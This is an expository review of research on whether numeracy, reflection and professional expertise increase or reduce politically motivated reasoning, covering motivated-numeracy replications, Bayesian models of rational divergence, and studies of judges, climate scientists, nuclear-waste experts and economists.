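Experiments with other material also give little reason to think that skill increases bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that more numerate people were less biased overall in judging climate evidence, but that numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes were related to the direction of their bias. The paper suggests that people may use numerical skill both to judge evidence fairly and to rationalize what they already believe, and that circumstances determine which use matters more.

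A preregistered British study from November 2025 looked at cognitive control instead of numeracy. Its 504 participants rated 4,963 news messages and tended to favor those that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. The researchers tested whether this bias was related to cognitive reflection (the tendency to question a first intuition) or inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an automatic response). Any relation was probably small. On political topics, the evidence leaned toward less bias among more reflective people, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. Kahan found more bias among reflective people in an earlier experiment with non-numerical evidence, so the results on reflection conflict too.

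The table lists the main experiments that used data tables to test motivated numeracy.

| Experiment | Participants | Topic | Did bias grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Climate change | Yes |
| Persson and colleagues | About 3,000 | Gun control | Mixed |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 | Several | No |
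| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | No |
| Lind and others | 1,015 | Refugees | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | COVID-19 | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control | Not by politics |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 | Gun control | No |

Many of the failed replications are weak evidence on their own because they used a small sample, an easy numeracy test or a data table that was easy to interpret. The strongest evidence comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, who avoided these problems, and from McKenna and Dunning, who also failed to replicate the effect on the original topic of gun control. Partisan bias has replicated much more consistently, with COVID-19 as the main exception. People are somewhat more likely to read data correctly when they like the conclusion. Numerate people seem to make fewer mistakes overall but to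 be about as biased as everyone else. If so, selective use of numerical skill probably doesn't explain why Americans with high science and numeracy scores are so divided over climate change.

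## How to tell identity protection from rational divergence

If numerate people are no more biased than others, something other than greater bias must explain why the gap between groups is wider among people who know more. Rational divergence could explain it without motivated reasoning. The gap could also widen because uninformed people answer more randomly, or because informed people know better which answer their side gives. All of these can produce the same survey results, so researchers need tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

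### How correct updating can drive people apart

Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and both read alarming reports about it from the same agency. The first trusts the agency and expects it to issue such a report 60% of the time if the chemical is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 3. The second thinks the agency exaggerates, especially when there is no real danger, and expects such a report 60% of the time if the chemical is dangerous and 75% of the time if it is safe. For this person the likelihood ratio is 0.8, so each report is weak evidence that the chemical is safe.

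Both people start at odds of 1 to 1 and multiply the odds by their own ratio after each report:

| Reports read | Trusts the agency | Distrusts the agency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 25% | 75 |

Both people apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet the more they read, the further apart they move. This is the strong form of knowledge-linked polarization. If the second person thought the reports were worthless (a likelihood ratio of 1), that person would stay at 50%, which would be the weak form.

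The question is then whether each person's trust is warranted. They can't both be right about how often the agency raises false alarms, and in principle they could check its record. That is easy with a weather forecaster but much harder with warnings about the climate decades from now. The first person could also be too confident because multiplying by 3 five times assumes that each report adds independent evidence. If all five rely on the same study, together they deserve little more weight than one.

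Trust can also change as evidence arrives. Suppose two people give the agency a 50% chance of being honest. An honest agency issues a warning 90% of the time if there is a danger and 10% of the time if there isn't, while a dishonest one issues a warning 90% of the time either way. One person starts out 80% sure of the danger and the other 20% sure. After one warning, the first person's trust falls from 50% to 45%, and the second person's falls to 22%. The second person reasonably trusts the agency less because it said something that seemed unlikely.

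In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky applied a model of this kind to climate change. They told Americans and Australians about the scientific consensus on human-caused warming and fitted a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, to the answers. In this network, support for free markets influenced both belief in warming and trust in climate scientists. The information brought Australian supporters and opponents of free markets closer together, but it made strong supporters in the United States less accepting of the idea that humans cause warming. In the model, this drop came from a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists and so treated their statements as evidence against human-caused warming (a likelihood ratio below 1).

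The model shows that correct updating could have produced these answers, but not that it did. It also doesn't explain why support for free markets goes with distrust of climate scientists, and identity protection is one possible reason. Models like these explain why people who have seen more evidence disagree more, but they explain greater disagreement among more numerate people only if those people also read more or learn more from what they read.

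### Why the same behavior fits both explanations

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes two designs used in most experiments on motivated reasoning. Researchers either present the same study as reaching a politically welcome or unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same information to a friendly or an opposing party. Both designs change more than the motive. Changing the conclusion may also change how well it fits what a person already believed, and changing the party may change how credible that person finds the source.

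An experiment by Kahan from 2013, which Tappin and colleagues describe in their paper on belief updating, shows why identity protection is hard to tell from rational divergence. People took a test of reflective thinking. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that skeptics do. They then judged how valid the test was. People on the left thought it was more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. This difference was largest among those who scored highest themselves. They may have been defending their group. But a liberal who has met few thoughtful climate skeptics would have a reason to doubt a test on which skeptics do better, even with no wish to defend a group.

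Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the "observational equivalence problem". In their model, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the new evidence:

new belief = old belief + *w* × (evidence − old belief)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the evidence seems more credible and the person is less sure of the old belief. Someone who wants to be accurate might give a climate report a low weight because they don't trust its source, while someone who wants to stay a skeptic might give it the same weight because its conclusion is unwelcome. Both end up with the same belief, so a researcher who knows only their beliefs before and after reading the report can't tell which motive each person had.

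Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which people read that scientists agree about human-caused climate change. Belief rose among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. These Republicans may have dismissed the message to protect their beliefs, or they may have already had little confidence in climate scientists.

Even when people's beliefs move in the opposite direction from the evidence, that does not prove they are protecting an identity. Druckman and McGrath point out that it can be sensible to do the opposite of what a well-informed speaker recommends if the speaker has interests opposed to yours and is addressing someone else.

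Their own dividing line is also hard to apply. In their simple model, people who want to be accurate judge a report's credibility without regard to their existing beliefs about the issue. But in the example of the honest or dishonest agency, the skeptic lost trust because of an earlier belief and had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) make the same point in *Reasoning about climate change*, arguing that a person can rationally conclude that a report is unreliable when it contradicts much of what they know.

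### Noisy answers and group cues

Noise in survey answers can create a widening gap even if knowledge has no relation to anyone's real views. Suppose the true average concern about a risk is 8 out of 10 in group A and 2 in group B, whatever people know. Half of the uninformed people and a tenth of the informed people don't think about the question and pick a number at random, which gives an average of 5. The survey would then show:

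| | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Group B | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of people who answered seriously. Only that share differs here, so the result looks like the strong form of polarization even though the true gap is the same.

If noise explains why polarization grows with knowledge, informed people should be further from the middle of the scale in both groups. Kahan and colleagues found roughly this for climate change in their 2010 survey. On nuclear power, however, egalitarian communitarians with higher test scores were closer to the middle, so noise can't explain all the results. Asking people the same question twice would test for noise more directly, since those who guess will often change their answers.

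Group cues could produce the same pattern. The table above would be identical if 90% of informed people and 50% of uninformed people knew their side's position and repeated it, while everyone else chose the middle of the scale. Group averages alone can't separate this explanation from noise.

Druckman and McGrath distinguish three reasons why someone might support a climate policy more when their own party sponsors it, only the first of which is motivated reasoning. They may want to protect their identity as a party member, they may infer something about the policy's contents from its sponsor, or they may just want to cheer for their party without having changed their mind.

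### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation would predict in its simplest form.

| Test | Identity protection | Rational divergence | Noisy answers | Group cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for prior beliefs and trust | Group identity still matters more among skilled people | Group identity no longer matters more among skilled people | Prior beliefs predict answers better among skilled people | Informed people still follow their side |
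| Pay for accurate answers | Little change if people believe what they say | Little change | Uninformed people may answer more carefully, widening the gap | The gap shrinks if people were only cheering |
| Change an issue's group meaning but not the evidence | The gap changes, most among skilled people | No change unless trust also changes | No change | Answers follow the group's new position |
| Track the direction of updates | Skilled people resist unwelcome evidence more than their trust in the source justifies | People move as their priors and trust imply, sometimes in opposite directions | Uninformed people move erratically | People move when their side does |
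| Check whether logically unrelated beliefs cluster | They cluster by group, most among skilled people | They cluster if people rely on the same sources for them | Clusters look weaker among uninformed people | They cluster where the group has known positions |
| Compare domain expertise with general skill | Experts stay divided if their identity is at stake | Experts who share evidence and trust converge | Real differences show up more clearly among experts | Knowing the group's position matters more than either |

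Researchers have run versions of most of these tests, but few of the results rule out more than one explanation.

### Adjusting for prior beliefs and trust

Party and prior belief overlap only partly, so researchers can study them separately. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes at least somewhat to climate change, while 8% of moderate Democrats said it does not.

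In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) ran three studies with the usual design but also measured what people already believed about the facts. After they adjusted for those beliefs, people's political identity still affected how they judged new information. However, they found no evidence that this effect was stronger among more sophisticated people, who instead relied more on their prior beliefs. In their gun-control data experiment, Stagnaro and colleagues also found that an effect of identity remained after adjusting for prior beliefs and did not grow with numeracy.

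This reliance on prior beliefs doesn't seem to depend on politics. Tappin's (2018) thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, which contains an earlier version of the work, describes experiments in which people decide whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises. Some of the conclusions are absurd but not political, such as that whales can walk. People with greater cognitive ability do better overall, but their prior beliefs also influence them more.

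Bago and colleagues varied how much people could think. American participants each read six arguments about climate change, three on each side, and rated how much they agreed with each one. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read. If people use reasoning to defend their party, those with time to think should have been more partisan. Time to think brought people's ratings closer to their prior beliefs about climate change, but it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

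These results count against the claim that reasoning makes partisans more biased, but they don't prove that the divergence is rational. First, people's prior beliefs might themselves come from earlier identity protection. If party loyalty shaped someone's view of warming ten years ago, adjusting for that view removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, which makes the effect of identity look too small. Second, a couple of survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of what looks like an effect of party could be an effect of beliefs the questions missed. That would make the effect of identity look too large.

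Third, if less sophisticated people answered more randomly, prior beliefs would also look more important among sophisticated people. The experiment by Bago and colleagues has the same problem, because people who are rushed and trying to remember a pattern of dots probably answer more randomly.

Fewer studies have adjusted for trust. When Pennycook and colleagues did so in their COVID-19 survey, the results supported rational divergence only in part.

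### Tracking how beliefs change

A more demanding test compares each person's change of belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues did this with 16 political statements, such as whether unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Half the statements favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. People rated how likely each statement was to be true, then saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers told them this signal was right two-thirds of the time. Someone who began at 60% and saw "TRUE" should have moved to 75%.

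In the first study, of 501 people, those who did better on a seven-question test of reflective thinking ended up closer to the correct answer under Bayes' rule (the correlation between test score and average error was −0.20). In the second study, of 1,004 people, participants judged for themselves how accurate the signals were, and the correlation was −0.18. The correlations were much weaker (−0.06 and −0.07) when errors were measured as ratios instead of differences. When the researchers repeated the first study with the signals hidden, the negative correlation disappeared. This suggests that reflective people used the signals better, and didn't just give steadier answers.

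More reflective people favored signals that were good for their party more than less reflective people did, but this is weaker evidence of identity protection than it first seems. In the second study, each extra correct answer on the reflection test was associated with moving 1.5 percentage points further on welcome signals but only 0.5 points further on unwelcome ones, and the second figure was not statistically significant. However, people in that study generally moved too little, so moving further brought them closer to the correct answer. The most reflective people treated welcome and unwelcome signals about equally. The less reflective ones seemed to be biased against their own party, which none of the explanations clearly predicts.

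The design could miss bias in how much people trust evidence, which is what identity protection is supposed to affect. The first study told participants how reliable the signals were. The second used participants' own estimates as the standard, so a belief based on a biased estimate would have counted as correct. The studies are therefore good evidence that reflective people combine their beliefs with new information fairly well, but weaker evidence that they judge sources fairly. A one-word signal also leaves less room for clever counterarguments than a news article does.

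Asking people to rate evidence instead of asking what they now believe can mislead in a different way. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. They criticized the research more than other people did, but they also became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Thaler that gives clearer evidence of bias. Participants first gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower, without knowing whether the message was reliable. Both messages were equally plausible to them, so they had no reason to trust one more than the other. Yet they tended to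 trust a message more when it moved their belief in the direction they wanted. Prior beliefs can't explain this, so at least some motivated reasoning seems to be real. But this bias would make polarization grow with knowledge only if it were stronger among people who knew more.

Outside such simple tasks, partisans do respond to evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research doesn't justify the view that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. The weaker effect in hostile contexts has more than one possible explanation, since hostility could give people more to lose by conceding a point but could also give them a reason to distrust the other side.

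### Changing the motive

Beliefs and motives are hard to separate afterward, so some researchers try to change the motive directly. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that earlier studies have not done this cleanly.

Druckman and McGrath describe one attempt to tell the two apart, an experiment in which people read about a 2007 American energy law, in some cases with an endorsement from one of the parties. Those asked to justify their position on the law ignored the endorsements. The others supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The result suggests that people can set party loyalty aside when they try to be accurate, but being asked for reasons may just have made them read the details instead of using the endorsement as a shortcut.

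Paying for correct answers also gives people a reason to be accurate. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. This suggests that some of the gap in ordinary surveys comes from people cheering for their party or guessing. But payment doesn't separate identity protection from rational divergence, because a person who sincerely holds a biased belief will give the same answer with or without payment. On a subject like climate change, people may also give the answer they expect the researcher to pay for.

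Little and Nunnari found a way to change the motive while giving everyone the same information, by varying the order in which people receive it. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 0.8 gives the same result as the reverse. But if people want to agree with their party, learning its position first should affect how they interpret the evidence that follows.

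In one study, participants read about real ballot propositions, saw examples of supporters or opponents from either party, and read a reason for or against the proposition. An endorsement from their own party influenced participants' voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favor did, but its influence was no greater when they saw it before the reason. In most experiments, the effect of the endorsement alone would have looked like motivated reasoning. The lack of an order effect suggests instead that people treated the endorsement as information about whether they would like the proposition.

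In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Arguing for the proposition instead of against it made people more willing to vote for it. The increase was about 7% among people who learned their side only after reading the evidence, and nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. Knowing their side beforehand therefore seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

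Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend more time arguing. This could be one reason politicians in eight countries were more divided over climate change than citizens. It could also apply to informed people who often argue about politics, but the study didn't test whether the effect grows with knowledge. Because the study gave everyone the same evidence, it also can't show whether loyalty affects what people choose to read.

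The Zika experiment by Kahan and colleagues changed how an issue was tied to group identity, but it did not hold the evidence fully fixed, so differences in trust could also explain the result.

### Unrelated beliefs and expertise

If someone's opinion of gun control predicts their opinion of climate change, evidence about either issue is unlikely to be the reason, since the effect of handgun bans on crime has no bearing on carbon dioxide. A common identity could explain the link, but so could rational divergence, because a person might get information on both subjects from the same news outlet or distrust government scientists in general.

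Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, measured something similar in Germany. They asked people to judge whether factual claims were true or false. The correct answer suited the left for some claims and the right for others. For example, it suits the left that Arctic summer sea ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does now, and it suits the right that building an electric car takes more energy than building a combustion-engine car. Someone who is much better at judging the first kind of claim than the second has a left-wing bias on this measure.

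In the second study, of 1,359 people, bias on climate and energy was moderately related to bias on migration and domestic security. Bias was also distinct from education and political knowledge, which doesn't fit well with the idea that either one makes people more biased. But a person who reads mostly left-leaning news will learn more facts that suit the left, without necessarily judging any of them unfairly. The measure can't separate the effect of that reading from a wish to agree with the left.

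Most of this research measures general skills or schooling, so it provides little evidence about domain expertise. Experts on a question have usually seen much of the same evidence, which should reduce disagreements from reading different things. They may still trust different methods or start from different theories, and some have reputations that depend on their positions. Lasting disagreement among them therefore wouldn't be enough to show whether they were reasoning well or protecting their positions. Researchers can learn more by recording the probabilities experts give before and after new evidence arrives, as some have done with forecasts of AI risk.

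### How the explanations can combine

The explanations are compatible, because identity can shape trust. A person might learn to distrust climate scientists from friends at 20, then spend the next 30 years interpreting new evidence correctly given that distrust. A study of any single year would find no error in their reasoning, even though their group originally caused the disagreement. Noise and group cues could then widen the measured gap between informed and uninformed people further.

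It can be rational to learn from friends whom to trust, since nobody can check most scientific claims alone. Druckman and McGrath note that people who hear different accounts of scientists' motives will naturally trust scientists differently. Trust that doesn't respond to a source's record would be better evidence of identity protection. Someone who learns that an agency's last ten warnings were all correct should take the next one more seriously. If people gained trust in accurate sources on their own side but not in equally accurate sources on the other side, differences in initial trust alone would not explain it.

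## Professionals judging inside their own field

Most of the studies described so far tested members of the public, and even the highest scorers had only done well on a short test. A judge or a climatologist has spent years on one kind of problem, with teachers and colleagues pointing out mistakes. That experience might keep politics out of their judgment in their own field, even if general skill doesn't. It might also make them better at defending what they already believe.

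### An experiment on judges

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this on 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone read two made-up cases that depended on an ambiguous law and decided, as a judge would, whether the defendants had broken it.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a wildlife refuge on the Mexican border, where the law prohibited depositing "junk" or "other debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were an aid group leaving water for migrants crossing illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who planned to drink the water while building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning center that, depending on the version, offered information on abortion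 or counseled women against it. The officer hadn't known that any law prohibited this, and participants had to decide whether someone can "knowingly" violate a law without knowing it exists.

The identity of the aid group, the construction workers or the center has no bearing on what the laws mean. If people's rulings change with it in the direction their worldview favors, their worldview must be affecting how they read the law. The public's rulings did change this way. In the border case, 77% of hierarchical individualists ruled against the aid group but only 41% ruled against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid group and 74% against the construction workers.

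The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that result suited their worldview, averaged over both cases, with 95% margins of error. The last column shows the gap, in standard deviations, between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians on a scale of concern about environmental risks such as global warming and air pollution. These gaps come from the published regression.

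| | Effect of worldview on legal rulings | Gap over environmental risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 (±6) | 1.40 |
| Law students | 12 (±14) | 1.12 |
| Lawyers | 2 (±14) | 0.66 |
| Judges | −5 (±12) | 1.12 |

Judges were clearly less biased than the public on the legal cases, since the difference of 27 points has a margin of error of 14. It is less certain that they had no bias at all. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the results are 20 times as likely if judges are unbiased as if they have a 10-point bias, but only about three times as likely as if they have a 5-point bias. For lawyers, the results fit no bias and a 5-point bias equally well. The students could have been as biased as the public or not biased at all.

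Lawyers agreed so widely on the police case that worldview could make little difference. Between 82% and 95% of them found a violation, depending on their worldview and the version they read. In the border case, between 25% and 40% found a violation, so worldview could have made a much larger difference, but no bias appeared there either.

The protection mostly disappeared when the questions were not about law. Judges were about four-fifths as divided as the public over environmental risks. All three legal groups were at least as divided as the public over social risks, such as legalizing marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people's judgment only when they are reasoning about the law. This is convincing for judges but less so for lawyers, who were less than half as divided as the public over environmental risks. Something besides legal training may have made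 lawyers less divided in general.

The environmental results also give some evidence against the idea that skill widens political gaps. Judges were slightly less divided over the environment than the public, even though state judges had scored about twice as high on a test of reflective thinking in an earlier study that Kahan and colleagues cite. If reflective people were better at defending their group's position, judges should have been more divided than the public. The evidence is weak, since judges differ from the public in many other ways.

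### Why training might help

Kahan and colleagues base their explanation on Howard Margolis, who studied how experts judge risk, and the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. On this account, professionals learn which features of a problem matter through long practice and by reviewing their successes and failures. They come to recognize these features as strong chess players recognize a promising position, without working through every move. An experienced judge who reads about the water containers notices whether the defendants meant to come back for them, and pays little attention to whose side the defendants are on.

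Kahan and colleagues think the same is probably true of climate scientists, and they see their own findings as a reason to doubt claims that political bias has distorted climate research. They acknowledge that studying the scientists themselves would provide stronger evidence. The two professions also differ in an important way, since scientists can all agree and still be wrong, while a reading of a law is correct largely because other lawyers and higher courts accept it. Judges can therefore learn the right answer by learning what their profession thinks.

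Judges don't agree on every legal question. Kahan and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Redding and Reppucci, who asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Judges' politics did not predict whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did predict whether they would treat it as decisive in ruling on the death penalty's constitutionality. Kahan and colleagues argue that this result does not show bias, because the constitutional question calls for a moral judgment. That seems right, but it means training may leave professionals divided on questions that depend partly on values.

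### Meteorologists and climate specialists

Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues surveyed 1,854 members of the American Meteorological Society for *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (2014). The table shows the percentage who said human activity had caused most of the warming of the past 150 years, by field and by what they had published in the previous five years.

| | Mostly on climate change | Mostly on other topics | Nothing |
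|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 78 | 71 | 38 |
| Meteorologists and atmospheric scientists | 61 | 57 | 35 |

These figures probably understate agreement with the usual scientific view that humans have caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. Six members wrote to say they would have answered differently if asked about the past 50 years. Among climate scientists who published mostly on climate change, 93% said humans had contributed at least partly to the warming, compared with 59% of meteorologists who had published nothing. Only 26% of invited members took part, and skeptics may have been more or less likely than others to respond.

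Political ideology predicted members' views on whether warming was happening and what caused it better than expertise did. The best predictor was how many climate scientists they thought believed in human-caused warming. Expertise may matter more than this suggests, because specialists read their colleagues' papers and are likely to know what they think. Adjusting the regression for perceived agreement removes any effect that expertise has by teaching people what the field has found.

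The results also don't show whether political gaps shrink with expertise, because Stenhouse and colleagues estimated the effects of ideology and expertise separately, and only an interaction between the two would show a change in the gap. The gap between liberal and conservative specialists might be smaller than the gap between liberal and conservative forecasters, or just as large.

Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, surveyed Earth scientists in 2019 and found that agreement on human-caused warming generally rose with expertise, from 91% to 100%. Of the 153 scientists whose climate expertise the researchers confirmed independently, 98.7% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years, everyone agreed.

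If 15 of the 153 were conservatives and both dissenters were among them, 87% of the conservatives would have agreed. In Pew's 2026 survey, about 20% of American Republicans with postgraduate degrees did. Years of climate research therefore seem to produce far more agreement between political opponents on this question than postgraduate education in general. But if only two or three of the 153 were conservatives, their answers would be almost no evidence of whether expertise leads political opponents to agree.

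Scientists outside the specialty divide along political lines more like the public does. Stenhouse and colleagues cite a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which covers all fields. About 94% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in the survey attributed warming mostly to human activity. In another study they cite, scientists' politics predicted their views on climate policy but not on the basic science.

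### Scientists and nuclear waste

Experts on nuclear waste have less evidence to judge from, because nobody has observed a permanent storage site for the thousands of years it has to last. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers in Colorado and New Mexico with those of the public in both states. Only 25% of the scientists thought permanent storage posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 56% of the public.

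The scientists were less worried than the public but disagreed with one another. Of the scientists, 43% thought permanent storage of radioactive waste posed little or no risk. When people rated from 1 to 10 how important it was for the government to reduce the risk from this waste, scientists' answers varied more than the public's (standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.1), partly because so many members of the public chose numbers near the top of the scale.

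Barke and Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) examined divisions among scientists, apparently in the same sample. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people without their consent. Regardless of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private laboratories.

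Jenkins-Smith and colleagues reported that political ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. Training could explain some of the scientists' disagreement, since biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue and engineers learn how to contain it. Most of the scientists probably weren't specialists in nuclear waste, though, so the results may reflect scientific training in general more than domain expertise.

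In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) reported a later survey on a narrower question, how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. They compared 872 scientists at four national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organization long critical of the nuclear industry. All had a master's degree or doctorate. Respondents chose between three models. In the threshold model, doses below some level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to the dose. In the third, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts.

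The researchers told participants that the data on low doses were inconclusive. Among the laboratory scientists, 70% thought the threshold model was the most likely, compared with 48% of the Union's members. The two groups differed by 22 points on a factual question, but they also came from different disciplines, with far more engineers at the laboratories. A review for the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, so the majority view among the laboratory scientists was not necessarily right.

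About half of each group wanted safety standards to be based on a more harmful model than the one they thought most likely. Scientists with egalitarian values were more likely to choose the most cautious standard, while how liberal or conservative they were made no clear difference. These choices need not reflect bias, because the evidence can't determine how careful a society should be when it doesn't know the risk, and scientists who agree on the facts can reasonably recommend different standards.

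### The role of feedback and evidence

These studies suggest the hypothesis that domain expertise makes people with different worldviews agree more where evidence is plentiful and they regularly find out whether they were right, and that worldview again influences their judgments where these conditions don't hold. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) makes the similar point that values influence scientists particularly "at the limits of their expertise". If the hypothesis is correct, worldview should matter less when economists study something they can measure than when AI researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

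The hypothesis fits the judges, who disagree along political lines about the climate but not about the wording of a law. It also fits the meteorologists. They find out the next day whether a forecast was right, but checking forecasts doesn't show them what has warmed the planet over 150 years.

Climate specialists fit only half of the hypothesis, because they have a great deal of evidence but can't rerun the last century without fossil fuels to check their conclusion. Their agreement suggests that plentiful evidence can be enough without quick feedback. Nuclear waste is harder to explain, since feedback on permanent storage is very poor and yet ideology did not predict scientists' views. The hypothesis still holds if "worldview" includes attitudes to imposing risk, but broadening the term this way makes the hypothesis less predictive.

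None of these studies measured the quality of feedback or evidence. If researchers call the evidence plentiful because experts agree, the hypothesis will fit every case. To avoid this, they would have to rate the evidence before looking at experts' opinions, for example by how often people in a field make predictions and how soon they learn the results.

### Selection and conformity

Selection could produce much of the same pattern. A profession could look united because people who would have disagreed never joined it. People who worry about radiation may choose biology over nuclear engineering, and conservatives who doubt climate change may avoid studying it. Barke and colleagues also expect that scientists tend to join organizations whose positions they already share.

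Selection explains the judges' results less well than training does. If the legal profession attracted people with mild views or an impartial temperament, judges should also have been much less divided over environmental risks than they were. The profession might still attract people who are unusually good at applying a rule to someone they dislike. The law students' results fall between those of the public and the lawyers, which is consistent with training gradually reducing bias, but their margin of error is wide and many students never become judges. Testing the same people before law school and after years of practice would separate selection from training more clearly.

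Pressure to conform is harder to rule out. Professionals care about their colleagues' approval, so they might protect their standing in the way that identity-protective cognition describes. Some members of the American Meteorological Society said that colleagues treated skeptical views with hostility, and perceived agreement among climate scientists was the best predictor of members' opinions. But someone who has not studied a question can rationally rely on colleagues who have. Skepticism might also lead members to underestimate how many climate scientists disagree with them, so the correlation doesn't show which belief came first.

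In surveys of Earth scientists, agreement that humans are causing warming rose among meteorologists from 64% in 2009 to 91% in 2019. It's unclear whether this rise reflects evidence or conformity, because both the evidence for human-caused warming and publicity about the scientific consensus grew over that decade. Conformity alone doesn't explain why the most active researchers agree most, since they have the most to gain professionally from proving an accepted view wrong. But they also depend most on their colleagues to review their papers and grant applications.

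The evidence is thin for such a broad hypothesis. Only the judges experiment tested professionals and the public on the same problem while varying which side the answer favored, and it used just two cases. The other studies are surveys, mostly of Americans, that record what scientists believe but not how they reached their views. A version of the judges experiment for climate scientists or radiation biologists would be a much better test. Researchers could give them identical data, vary whether the conclusion it supports is politically welcome, and include both questions where the field has plenty of evidence and questions where it has little.

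## Political division among economists

Economists learn much the same theory and statistics, and many questions they study, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, also divide political parties. If training keeps politics out of professional judgment, liberal and conservative economists should give similar answers, at least where there is plenty of evidence. There are also enough conservative economists to compare the two groups. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024) cites a study of Californian voter registrations that found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican among academic economists, compared with 44 among sociologists.

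### Agreement on an expert panel

In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analyzed how a panel of 41 prominent economists from seven leading American departments responded to 80 statements about economic policy. Each week, the University of Chicago's business school had asked the panelists whether they agreed with a statement.

Panelists contradicted the consensus in only 6% of answers, either by disagreeing with a statement that the panel as a whole supported or by agreeing with one it opposed. Nobody did so on 32 of the statements. This measure of agreement is generous because it does not count "uncertain" or "no opinion" as dissent, and these made up about a quarter of answers. Counting every answer that differed from the most common one raises the figure to 30%.

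Panelists agreed with each other much more on questions economists had already studied. The table shows how many percentage points less common each kind of answer was on those questions than on statements with no academic literature.

| Type of statement | Uncertain | Against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Follows directly from undergraduate price theory | 25 | 8 |
| Large academic literature | 23 | 7 |
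| A few academic publications | 5 | 3 |

Panelists were most divided over the statement that fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods. They split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure. Fracking was a new subject with little research, and the two parties had no obvious reason to disagree about its effect on exports.

Specialists were about 3 percentage points less likely than other panelists to be uncertain about a statement in their own field, and no more likely to contradict the consensus. Pairs of panelists who shared a field also tended to agree more than other pairs did. Expertise was therefore associated with slightly more agreement, but the comparison is narrow because leading economists also know a good deal about fields outside their own.

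### Whether the panel splits by politics

Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps. Pairs of panelists who had worked in Washington for different parties were no more likely to disagree than other pairs. A statistical search for groups with similar answers found only three or four panelists who differed from the rest, and from each other.

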